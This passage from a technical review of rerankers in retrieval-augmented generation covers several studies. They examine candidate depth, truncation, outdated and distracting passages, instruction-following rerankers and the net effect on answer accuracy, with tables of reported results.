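Every reranker improved the results of mistral-embed, the weakest retriever, and the best raised the score by about 40%. The resulting score was still only 0.364, probably because many relevant documents were missing from the candidates. On another set of full documents, the retriever scored 0.407 alone and 0.676 with the best reranker. Reranking helped less where the retriever was already good. On a set of news texts split into chunks, the retriever scored 0.658 alone and between 0.604 and 0.678 with reranking, and two of the rerankers lowered its score.

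In the middle column, where documents were cut to 1,024 tokens, all seven rerankers did worse than three of the four retrievers. This is probably because the retrievers had indexed more of each document than the rerankers received, so the relevant part was often missing from the rerankers' input. Short passages avoid this problem, but not every collection has them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, found that a limit of 512 tokens, a common default in retrieval software, would have cut short about 87% of their training pairs.

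### More candidates, worse rankings

A longer candidate list raises the best result a reranker can achieve, so it seems sensible to score as many candidates as the budget allows. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two rerankers from Voyage, one from Cohere, and the open models from Jina and BGE. The makers describe all five as cross-encoders, though outsiders can't check the commercial ones. The candidates came from BM25 and two embedding models, one from Voyage and one from OpenAI.

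Five of the eight datasets were academic and deliberately hard, including biology questions that require reasoning and scientific claims that need evidence. The other three were business datasets of financial filings, manufacturing documents and the documentation of Databricks, where most of the researchers worked. Jacob and colleagues cut every document to 512 tokens, reduced the larger collections to about 10,000 documents, and varied the number of candidates from 10 to more than 5,000. They measured recall at 10, the share of a question's relevant documents that reach the top ten.

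The rerankers improved recall on most datasets when they reordered fewer than 100 candidates. Beyond 100, recall fell, and with the longest lists many rerankers did worse than the embedding retriever whose results they were reordering. The gap between the rerankers and a perfect reranker widened as the list grew. When the rerankers scored the entire collection without a retriever, they were often less accurate than the embedding models, which need much less compute.

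The one exception was BM25 on the company data, where reranking always helped and helped more with depth. But the embedding models were nearly twice as effective as BM25 there, so reranking a few of their results would have beaten reranking thousands from BM25. Depth also affected which reranker looked best. On some datasets, the larger Voyage model scored higher than the smaller one with 50 candidates but lower with 500.

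Jacob and colleagues first wrote that recall dropped "precipitously", but in the July 2025 revision they describe the decline as gradual. Either way, the usual depth of 25 to 100 candidates is within the range where the rerankers mostly helped.

A small error rate can cause the decline. If a reranker scores one irrelevant document in 500 above the relevant one, an average of 0.2 documents rank ahead of it when there are 100 candidates. With 5,000 candidates, the average is ten, and the relevant document drops out of the top ten.

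Some of the errors that Jacob and colleagues found are hard to explain by a document's resemblance to the query. For a query about how a chemical activator binds to two human ion channels, the BGE reranker moved a trial of exercise programmes for older people from 3,646th place to third, and the relevant paper fell from first place to 35th. For a query about a rare syndrome in Gabonese children, Cohere's reranker favoured a garbled document that was partly about a dishwashing sink. The researchers picked these cases from queries on which recall had fallen, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

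Jacob and colleagues suggest that training is one cause. An embedding model can learn from thousands of irrelevant texts at once, while a cross-encoder has to process every question-text pair. In the mGTE model family, the embedding model was trained with 16,384 random irrelevant texts per batch and the reranker with four. A reranker may therefore have seen few documents as remote from the question as those at rank 3,000. Another suggestion is that reranking helps because the reranker's errors differ from the retriever's, so the combination is better than either alone, but only while the retriever still limits which documents are reranked.

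Jacob and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a listwise reranker, giving it the candidates in windows of 20 with a step of 10. It ranked more accurately than the cross-encoders and lost less accuracy at depths up to 1,000. Sometimes it returned no usable ranking, in up to 19% of calls on the financial data. In almost all of these cases it had classed none of the documents as relevant, whereas a cross-encoder scores every document even when none is relevant.

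Listwise models that read all the candidates in one input also have a depth limit. *RubricRanker*, from *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), brought no further gains beyond about 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another, and sometimes did worse. The test measured a research agent's final output, so the cause may lie partly outside the ranking.

### Unfamiliar questions and languages

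Developers usually use off-the-shelf rerankers, most of which were trained on web searches. Lysenstøen (2026), in *Training-Free Lexical—Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*, tested a popular one, a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, on a chat assistant's memory. The task was to find which earlier session of a long conversation held the answer to a new question, using 1,978 questions about ten conversations. A combination of BM25 and embeddings put the right session first for 70.1% of questions. Reordering the top ten results with the cross-encoder lowered this to 63.3%, a loss with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 9.3 points.

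Lysenstøen attributes the loss to the difference between web queries and conversational questions, which often require some inference. Another possible cause is that the reranker lacked the text it needed, as with the German documents. It received only the best-matching turn of each session, while the first stage had also used BM25 scores for the session. The study tested one reranker in one configuration and did not score answers. Since the reranker only reordered ten sessions, passing all ten to the model would give the same hit rate as without reranking.

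Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a fuller comparison on Greek. Their reranker was a Nemotron cross-encoder from NVIDIA, which does not list Greek as a supported language for the model. They used the same first stage throughout, an embedding model they had already trained on Greek, and reranked its top 50 results. They compared the original reranker and a version trained further on Greek with the first stage's own order, which they call the no-rerank floor.

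| | Smaller test (750 queries) | Larger test (2,580 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone, nDCG@10 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Change with the off-the-shelf reranker | −0.006 | +0.032 |
| Change with the adapted reranker | +0.047 | +0.061 |

On the smaller test, the off-the-shelf reranker's overall effect was indistinguishable from zero because gains and losses cancelled out. It improved ranking on legal documents by 0.039 and worsened it on the general set by 0.050. On the larger test it clearly helped, although not on every subject. The two tests also used different document collections, so the results may not differ because of the number of queries. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew their conclusion that an off-the-shelf reranker contributes nothing and now call its benefit inconsistent.

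The reported advantage of the adapted reranker is better supported, since it appeared in both tests, but its size is probably overstated. A language model wrote the questions from the passages, so they share more vocabulary with the answers than real users' questions do. In an unpublished check on real queries, the system's margin over BM25 was less than half as large.

Without the floor as a baseline, the smaller test would have shown only that the adapted reranker beat the original by 0.053. A developer could have taken that as a reason to adapt the reranker without learning that the original added nothing. Many published comparisons of rerankers omit this baseline.

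### Passages that resemble an answer

Irrelevant passages are easiest to rank when they are plainly off the subject. Chen, Long and colleagues (2025), in *SciRerankBench*, tested 13 rerankers on questions from biology, physics, chemistry, geography and mathematics, each with 100 candidate passages. They varied the kind of irrelevant text:

- Random: 95 passages from other scientific fields alongside 5 relevant ones.
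- Similar but irrelevant: 10 passages close to the question in embedding space that do not contain the answer, among 90 ordinary candidates.
- Counterfactual: 10 passages in which a language model had replaced the key names, numbers or causal relations of a relevant passage with plausible false ones, again among 90 ordinary candidates.

Most rerankers brought nearly all the relevant passages into the top ten when the other passages were random. With the similar and counterfactual passages, rerankers placed irrelevant text near the top. Cross-encoders did best. The most accurate one, from Mixedbread, was also among the slowest and took about 11 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for two other cross-encoders.

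The size of the differences is uncertain. Chen and colleagues quote 33.7% and 33.0% for LLM2Vec, a weaker model, on the two difficult kinds of passage. In their appendix, however, these are scores for generated answers to another kind of question, and LLM2Vec's ranking scores are above 80%. Good ranking scores did not guarantee good answers in this study either.

The counterfactual test is also somewhat unfair to the rerankers. A passage with an altered number is as relevant to the question as the original, and nothing in the text reveals the change. A reranker could demote the passage only if it had already learned the right answer or if it compared the passage with the others.

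The difficulty with similar passages follows from how rerankers learn. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a typical procedure. A cross-encoder's output for each pair of question and passage becomes a probability p that the passage is relevant, and training reduces

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a passage labelled relevant and 0 for any other. What the model learns therefore depends on which passages carry the label 0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected them with an embedding model, taking passages from the same field that were fairly close to the question. They skipped the closest ones, since some of these might be relevant after all, and they dropped near-copies of the relevant passage. In a sample, the average similarity to the question was 0.687 for relevant passages and 0.474 for the others.

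These are sensible precautions against wrong labels, but they leave topical closeness alone able to separate most of the training pairs, so a model can achieve a low loss by learning to score it. They also remove the contrasts that later cause trouble, such as two passages that differ in one date or name. The sink and the exercise trial are at the opposite extreme, so far from the query's topic that a reranker seldom sees such texts in training.

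Outdated passages are a common kind of near-copy in practice. An, Lee and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a test from them called *FRESCO*. They looked for facts that had changed since 2020, such as which team a footballer plays for, and matched them to old and new versions of the Wikipedia page. Each of the 7,316 queries asks for the current fact and comes with one passage that states it and 50 that don't. Some of the 50 are outdated, and others come from the current page but lack the answer. Every query and passage has a date. Human annotators agreed with 98.5% of the automatic labels in a sample of 200.

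An, Lee and colleagues scored 19 rerankers by mean average precision. With only one relevant passage per question, this is the average of 1/rank, multiplied by 100, so a reranker that always put the right passage second would score 50. Scores ranged from 24 to 66 when the question explicitly asked for the latest fact. Among the irrelevant passages that rerankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. This proportion depends on the mix of candidates, because if 85% of the 50 candidates were outdated, random errors would also produce 85%. The low scores are better evidence that rerankers often fail to put the latest fact first, since the dates were available to them.

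The score of the best reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, dropped from 66.3 to 58.5 when the question implied the present only through its tense ("Who is handling the head coaching duties?"). It still ranked the right passage in its top ten for 96% of these questions, but this hit rate at 10 doesn't show that the model writing the answer would often receive an outdated passage above the current one.

Conditions in the question cause similar errors. Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026), in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, use the example of a question about the original Broadway production of *Wicked*. The right answer is Kristin Chenoweth, but the retrieved web pages mention Ariana Grande, from the film, more often. Those pages are accurate and on topic, but they answer a slightly different question.

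Hsia and colleagues gave two cross-encoders a short list of candidate answers for each question. Each cross-encoder scored the 20 retrieved pages against the question and each candidate, then chose the candidate with the highest-scoring page. On 294 questions where the pages mentioned a wrong candidate more often than the right one, the larger cross-encoder, BGE-large, chose correctly 41.5% of the time. The typical question had only two candidates, so guessing would have done about as well or better. Using the average page score instead of the highest lowered BGE-large's accuracy to 20.4%.

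The language model Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 75.9% of the time when asked directly, and 92.5% of the time with the procedure that Hsia and colleagues propose, in which it lists the question's requirements, checks each candidate against all of them and compares the results. That procedure takes about four model calls per question. Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, reached 94.6% with a single call in its thinking mode. The comparison puts the cross-encoders at a disadvantage, because they were trained to rank passages rather than choose between answers. Still, it suggests that scoring one passage at a time captures a question's subject better than its conditions.

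### Giving the instruction to the reranker

A conventional cross-encoder receives only the question and the passage, but rerankers built on language models can also take an instruction. A developer can use the instruction to specify what counts as relevant, for instance "prefer the most recent source", before the cut-off removes the lower-ranked passages.

An, Lee and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-Reranker-8B by searching for better instructions automatically. A language model described the errors that an instruction led to and rewrote the instruction to correct them. It also merged pairs of instructions with different strengths. After each round, the search kept up to four instructions that no other beat at ranking on both FRESCO and ordinary questions from Natural Questions, where the dates were random and irrelevant. The table compares the two extremes of the final set with other methods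 by mean average precision.

| Method | FRESCO | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Optimised instruction, best on FRESCO | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Optimised instruction, best on ordinary questions | 68.9 | 62.3 |
| Further training of the reranker on both kinds | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Separate score for recency (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |

A better instruction raised the FRESCO score by 17 points and lowered the score on ordinary questions by 1.5. It did slightly better on FRESCO than further training, which changes the reranker's weights, and it avoided the heavy loss caused by adding a fixed preference for recent text. The reranker could therefore already use the dates. Huq and colleagues similarly found that answering models hold information about sufficiency that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The gain depends on having a reliable date on every passage, which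 many collections lack. The search for the instruction also learned from questions built the same way as the test questions, so an instruction written by hand for another collection may achieve less.

Developers may want to set conditions other than recency, and rerankers differ greatly in how well they follow them. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) describes DMReranker, which splits a request into small questions about each document and multiplies the answers, so that failing one condition lowers the whole score. The test covers six kinds of condition: intended audience, required keywords, format, language, length and source. Its main measure, WISE, is higher when a reranker moves suitable documents up in response to an instruction. Averaged over the six, DMReranker scored 50.9, GPT-4o 33.5 and RankZephyr, the strongest open reranker on this measure, 14.5.

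GPT-4o and DMReranker ranked almost equally well without instructions, with nDCG@10 of 83.8 and 82.9, but differed in how well they followed conditions, so ordinary ranking quality is a poor guide to that ability. The gap was largest on audience, where DMReranker scored 52.1 and GPT-4o 7.4. GPT-4o did better on keywords and language, which a model can check by reading the text. None of the six conditions requires the passage to contain the answer, the requirement that matters most for distracting passages.

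DMReranker's lead also depends on the measure. SICR, a stricter score, counts a case only if the ranking responds correctly both to the instruction and to its reversal. On the source condition, DMReranker had its best WISE score, 65.2, and one of its worst SICR scores, 10.0.

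## How distracting the passages are that survive reranking

Unlike ranking tests, the distracting effect can show whether the irrelevant passages that a reranker keeps are unusually misleading, which would lower a1 and a0.

### What the distracting effect measures

Amiraz and colleagues define the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage p for a question q as

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

P is the probability that the answering model follows the abstention instruction and outputs NO-RESPONSE. The researchers append NO-RESPONSE to the prompt and record the probability that the model assigns to its first token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

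The measure records how readily a model disobeys an instruction to abstain, not exactly how often the passage misleads it. A model that names the right film from memory scores as badly as one that copies the wrong film from the passage. This could happen often with well-known facts. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, given no passages, correctly answered 92.2% of a sample from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A refusal worded differently from the instruction, such as "The passage does not mention this", also counts as an answer.

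Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory. They therefore use the distracting effect to compare passages for the same question, where answering from memory would raise every score alike. This reasoning supports comparisons between ranks or search methods, but not their fixed thresholds, which class a passage as hard if its distracting effect is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. With Falcon-3-3B, for example, many fairly harmless passages score near 1 and so count as hard.

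### Why the top of the list distracts most

Amiraz and colleagues measured the effect on 4,700 questions, many about obscure subjects, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and PopQA. For each question, a dense retriever fetched 20 passages from Wikipedia and a cross-encoder, bge-reranker-v2-m3, reordered them. They removed every passage that contained the reference answer or, according to a separate model, implied it. They then scored the remaining passages with seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

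On average, irrelevant passages at higher ranks distracted the models more, with or without the reranker. Reranking also raised the average distracting effect in the top five places.

One comparison tested eight methods of finding a distracting passage, each supplying one passage per question. Four methods took the first irrelevant passage from a list of search results, and the other four had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a passage designed to mislead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the passage from the reranked list was the most distracting of the eight, or tied for it, on 52.0% of the questions. The figure was 41.3% for the same retriever without reranking and 27.2% for the best of the four kinds of written passage.

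The passage about the later run of *One Piece* came from a reranked list, and its distracting effect was 1.00 for all seven models, even Llama-3.3-70B. The passage matches the series and the channel named in the question and gives a date. A cross-encoder that responds to these matches will score it highly, and an answering model that does the same will have a date to copy. To reject the passage, either model would have to distinguish the later run from the first broadcast.

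Amiraz and colleagues attribute their result to correlated errors, because the features that get an irrelevant passage through the search can also mislead the answering model. The reranker therefore removes many passages that the answering model would have ignored anyway, and keeps many that would mislead it. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same difference in difficulty. A language model that assessed the documents before answering easily distinguished the evidence from passages that belonged to other questions. Generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to distinguish from the evidence, although the assessment still improved the answers.

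Wrong labels may account for part of the trend. Some questions have valid answers that the dataset doesn't list, and Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a passage containing one for a distracting passage. A model that answers from such a passage is correct but still raises the average, and a good reranker would move these passages to the top.

The same passages also tended to distract different models. Amiraz and colleagues compared how each pair of models ordered the passages by distracting effect, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, or from 0.58 to 0.76 when Falcon-3-3B was excluded. The researchers call this very high and conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage. Correlations of this size still allow many exceptions, though. For example, a passage about early airbag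 patents had a distracting effect of 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.00 for Qwen-2.5-7B. When asked when a car first had an airbag, the smaller model gave the date of a patent application.

### What a distracting passage costs

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether such passages matter when the answer is also in the prompt. They gave each model a gold passage from Natural Questions, alone or with one distractor, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

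| Model | Gold passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 points |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 points |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 points |
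| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 points |

Larger models lost less, but even the 70-billion-parameter model lost about six points. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because checking only whether a response contains the correct answer misses some errors.

Four hard distractors seem to lower accuracy only slightly more than one does. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, surrounded one relevant passage with either four weak or four hard distractors. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower with the hard ones, depending on the model. With a single distractor, the equivalent gap in the table above is 4.9 to 8.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and scoring, but it suggests that extra distractors mostly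 affect questions where one is already enough to mislead the model.

Distractors may affect questions that need several facts differently. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that one distractor lowered answer quality by 13.5% on three-step questions and 14.4% on four-step ones, and that a second distractor caused a sharper drop. Quality fell more on two-step questions than on three- or four-step ones.

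Reordering the passages does not solve the problem. Cuconasu and colleagues placed a hard distractor among weak ones and found that it harmed Qwen-2.5-7B more at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The model also used a relevant passage best at the two ends. A reranker tends to put both relevant and distracting passages near the top, so placing the top-ranked passages at the ends increases the influence of both. With five reranked passages, none of the orders they tested gave significantly different results from a random order. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing the highest-scoring passages at the two ends improved accuracy, but only when the prompt held many passages.

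### Whether reranking amplifies the problem

Amiraz and colleagues conclude that reranking "amplifies the problem", but their average covers only the irrelevant passages, and a reranker usually leaves fewer of those at the top. Suppose the retriever's top five contain one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones with a distracting effect of 0.4 each. After reranking, the top five contain three relevant passages and two irrelevant ones with a distracting effect of 0.6 each. The average distracting effect has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, but the total has fallen from 1.6 to 1.2, and the prompt has two more relevant passages.

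Cuconasu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting the questions with at least one hard distractor among the top passages, so a relevant passage never adds to the count. The table gives the percentage of such questions for Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The reranker reordered 25 candidates.

| Search method | Top 5 | Top 10 | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 49.8% | 62.8% | 76.1% |
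| Dense retriever, reranked | 52.7% | 65.5% | 76.1% |
| BM25 | 37.1% | 50.5% | 66.5% |
| BM25, reranked | 49.3% | 59.6% | 66.5% |

Reranking moved hard distractors up the list, noticeably when applied to BM25's results but only slightly when applied to the dense retriever's. Compared with the dense retriever's top five, BM25's probably include more passages that are too off-topic to be misleading. The reranker replaces some of these with on-topic passages, both relevant and distracting.

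The two tables allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the hard distractors that reranking adds. A hard distractor lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.7 points when the gold passage was also present. If that loss applies to the additional 12.2% of questions that get a hard distractor after BM25 and reranking, overall accuracy falls by about one point. With the dense retriever, the additional share is 2.9%, and the loss is about a quarter of a point. The loss could be larger on questions for which the prompt has no relevant passage, since a distractor may then displace an answer that the model remembers. But the gain in hit rate can easily be larger than the loss, and in both studies reranking improved accuracy overall, though sometimes only by a tiny amount.

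Accuracy alone doesn't show whether distracting passages make a model refuse or answer wrongly, so Trappolini and colleagues counted refusals and wrong answers separately in an experiment on five question sets, one of them biomedical. They retrieved 25 passages per question and simulated two perfect rerankers, each choosing five. Both put all relevant passages first. One filled the remaining places in the retriever's order, and the other chose the passages that distracted the answering model least. They instructed the model to abstain if the passages were insufficient.

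With the less distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose only from 73.5% to 75.1%, but its wrong answers fell from 10.6% to 4.9%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%. None of the six models gained more than two percentage points of accuracy. The main harm of distracting passages was thus that models answered when they should have declined.

A real reranker could not match the second selection, which relied on relevance labels and on testing every passage on the answering model. The selection was also partly circular, because it favoured irrelevant passages on which the model abstained when it received them one at a time, so the model was likely to abstain more when it received them together. The experiment shows what a reranker could gain by avoiding distracting passages, and a perfect score on conventional relevance labels would not bring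 that gain.

Trappolini and colleagues also built a measure of search results that takes distraction into account:

UDCG = σ((1/k) × Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) × Σ u⁻)

k is the number of passages in the prompt. For each relevant passage, u⁺ is the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone. For each irrelevant passage, u⁻ is the negative of its distracting effect. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. With γ set to 1/3, a fully distracting passage cancels a third of the contribution of a fully usable relevant one.

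The experiment measured how well UDCG and nDCG predicted whether a set of five passages would lead to a correct answer, a refusal or a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.515 for nDCG, 0.611 for UDCG and 0.599 for UDCG without the distraction term. The distraction term mattered more for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the correlation was 0.605 with it and 0.553 without it. Much of the improvement over nDCG therefore came from grading the relevant passages by how well the model can use them.

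### Stronger search, harder distractors

If correlated errors explain the results for rerankers, a better retriever should also return irrelevant passages that are more harmful. Jin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt held one gold passage and a growing number of irrelevant ones, up to about 40. The irrelevant passages came from one of four sources: the dense retriever e5, the weaker dense retriever Contriever, BM25, or random sampling. They took the highest-ranked passages that did not contain the reference answer and shuffled them with the gold passage.

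Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant passages grew. It fell most with passages from e5, the strongest retriever, and least with random ones. On Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro was robust to random passages but not to retrieved ones. The same pattern appeared on PopQA.

One of the paper's examples helps explain the difference. For a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, e5 returned five irrelevant passages about the country's geography, winds and seasons. BM25 returned passages about the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom, which a model can more easily ignore.

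The example also shows a weakness in the labels. The reference answer is "Till September". One of the BM25 passages describes a wet season in south-eastern Nigeria that ends in September and adds that south-west winds bring the heavy rains. It comes close to answering the question, but the filter treated it as irrelevant because it doesn't contain the exact reference string. Some of the passages labelled irrelevant were therefore probably useful.

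Because every prompt contained the gold passage, this experiment fixes h at 100% and measures only a1. In practice, the stronger retriever also finds more answers. Recall in the top 40 passages for Natural Questions was 0.90 with e5 and 0.73 with BM25. When Jin and colleagues used the real search results, accuracy with e5 peaked after fewer passages and then declined faster. Despite e5's more harmful distractors, Gemma-2-9B still scored higher with it, at roughly 47% to 54% compared with 28% to 42% with BM25 over the range up to 40 passages. The advantage of e5 would have been larger with a shorter list.

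*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) argues that even when a reranker puts highly relevant passages first, distracting passages that remain after them can lead to a wrong answer.

### Newer models and whole documents

Most of these results come from models released in 2024. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on long documents such as financial reports and product manuals. Each of the 270 questions could be answered from one source document. The researchers added two or four other documents, either random or on a similar topic. All the added documents had 10 to 40 pages, so any difference between the two kinds should come mainly from topic rather than prompt length. The instruction was to use only the documents and to reply "Not answerable" if they did not contain the answer.

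| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 4 similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

For gpt-5-mini, similar documents were worse than random ones by 3.0 points with two documents and by 4.1 points with four. The two results combined are statistically significant (p = 0.016). The other models show no consistent pattern. Random documents were worse than similar ones for gemini-3.5-flash with four documents and for grok-4.3 with two.

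The 3.0-point gap on 270 questions is a difference of eight answers. Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once and describe their result as directional. The similar documents were also longer in total than the random ones, by about 11% with two documents and 6% with four, so length may explain a little of the gap.

The smaller losses do not prove that newer models have overcome the problem, because the experiment tested topically similar documents in general rather than passages that survive reranking. Luo and colleagues used no retriever or reranker. They chose documents that resemble the source document, while a reranker selects passages that resemble the question. A financial report from a similar company may share the topic but contain nothing that looks like the answer. Automatic checks and a human reviewer had also removed candidates that might reveal the answer.

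### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also trained models on distracting passages. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages and the reference answer. The passages were the retriever's top five in one version and the top five after reranking in another. In the third version, called Hard, half the questions came with one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers could find, and the other half came with five distracting passages.

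On a test set that mixed all three kinds of passage, the Hard version did best in seven of eight comparisons, leading the other two by up to 7.6 points. But this result depends on the mixture. The table breaks down the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions by the passages in the test prompts.

| Training passages | Tested on the retriever's top five | Tested on the reranked top five | Tested on Hard passages | All tests |
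|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.2% | 50.7% | 31.0% | 40.3% |
| Retriever's top five | 54.9% | 54.4% | 39.1% | 46.9% |
| Reranked top five | 53.6% | 55.9% | 39.1% | 47.0% |
| Hard | 51.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 49.4% |

The Hard version leads overall because of the Hard tests, which, judging by the totals, make up about half of the test set. On reranked passages, which are closest to what a deployed system would supply, it scored five points lower than the model trained on reranked passages and no better than the untrained model. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same order on PopQA and TriviaQA. Results for the smaller model were mixed, and on TriviaQA its Hard version also scored best on reranked passages.

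Most of the gain came from questions without a relevant passage. Hard training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these from 12.8% to 32.0%, but only from 56.7% to 59.8% on questions with a relevant passage, where training on reranked passages reached 63.2%. The training target was always the reference answer, even when all five passages were distracting, so the model learned to answer from memory rather than decline. Hard training therefore has much the same aim as a fallback instruction, and a developer who wants the system to abstain would need different training examples.

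## Answer accuracy with and without a reranker

A reranker raises the hit rate but also moves distracting passages up the ranking. To find out which effect is larger, researchers run the same pipeline with and without the reranker and compare the accuracy of the answers. Cuconasu and colleagues did this with 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They searched Wikipedia with either BM25 or the dense retriever BGE and passed five passages to Qwen-2.5-7B. In the reranked runs, bge-reranker-v2-m3 first reordered the top 25 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three orderings of the five passages.

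| Search method | Best passage first | Best passage last, next to the question | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
| BM25, reranked | 59.3% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| Dense retriever | 68.0% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| Dense retriever, reranked | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% |

### Weak and strong first stages

Reranking raised answer accuracy by eight to nine points with BM25 and by 0.5 to 2.6 points with the dense retriever. BM25 with a reranker still scored about nine points below the dense retriever without one, so a developer using BM25 would have gained about twice as much by switching to the dense retriever as by adding a reranker.

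The half-point gain amounts to eight answers out of 1,500. If reranking changed whether the answer was correct on a tenth of the questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.6 points in either direction. Cuconasu and colleagues did not test whether the gains from reranking were statistically significant. But they tried five passage orders with both five and ten passages in the prompt, and accuracy was higher with the reranked dense results in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The comparisons reuse the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments, but they are consistent with a small real gain of about two points.

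Retrieval improves accuracy less when a model can already answer the questions without it. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama-3.3-70B answered 72.1% correctly without any passages and about 74% to 75% with five reranked ones, so retrieval and reranking together added two or three percentage points. They added about 25 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered 44.5% correctly without passages. Developers mostly use RAG for documents that a model has not memorised, where even a large model would depend more on the passages.

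Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, also started from BM25 but found smaller gains. Each model was given a claim and three passages and decided whether the claim was true. On 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, reranking with bge-reranker-v2-m3 raised accuracy by 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 1.8 to 6.2) and by 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B (1.2 to 3.9). The intervals for Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B included zero. On RAGuard, a set of 2,119 claims for which search often returns misleading evidence, reranking changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.3 points across the four models.

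The true/false format probably explains part of the difference. A model that guesses between true and false is right about half the time, so a0, the accuracy without a relevant passage, is near 50%. Raising the hit rate by ten points can therefore raise accuracy by only about five.

Du's averages also combine opposite effects on true and false claims. For Qwen2.5-3B on FEVER, the published figures imply that reranking raised accuracy on true claims by about 13 points and lowered it on false claims by about 5. Perhaps passages that match a claim more closely make a small model more likely to accept it.

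How users phrase their questions also affects how well first-stage retrieval works. *Out of Style* (2025) tested two dense retrievers on original questions and on versions rewritten in a different linguistic style, which retrievers handle less well. A cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO improved retrieval by 7.4% and answers by 1.8% on the original questions, and by 16.6% and 8.5% on the rewritten ones. Dataset questions are often tidier than what people type, so benchmarks may understate how much a reranker helps in practice.

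A reranker also needs to measure something that the retriever does not. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reranking had little measurable effect. The reranker used an embedding similarity related to the one that produced the candidate list, so it had little new information to correct the order with.

### The order of the passages in the prompt

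In the experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, answer accuracy with reranked dense results was almost three points higher when the best passage came last instead of first. The question follows the passages in their prompt, so the last passage is nearest to it. Changing the order takes no extra computation, so it is easy to combine with a reranker.

To find out how much passage order could matter, the researchers first placed one relevant passage among weak distractors, using questions that were not in the main test. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 82.7% correctly with the relevant passage fifth and 79.0% with it second. When they replaced one weak distractor with a hard one, accuracy was 76.7% with the relevant passage fifth and the hard distractor third, and 71.6% with the two swapped.

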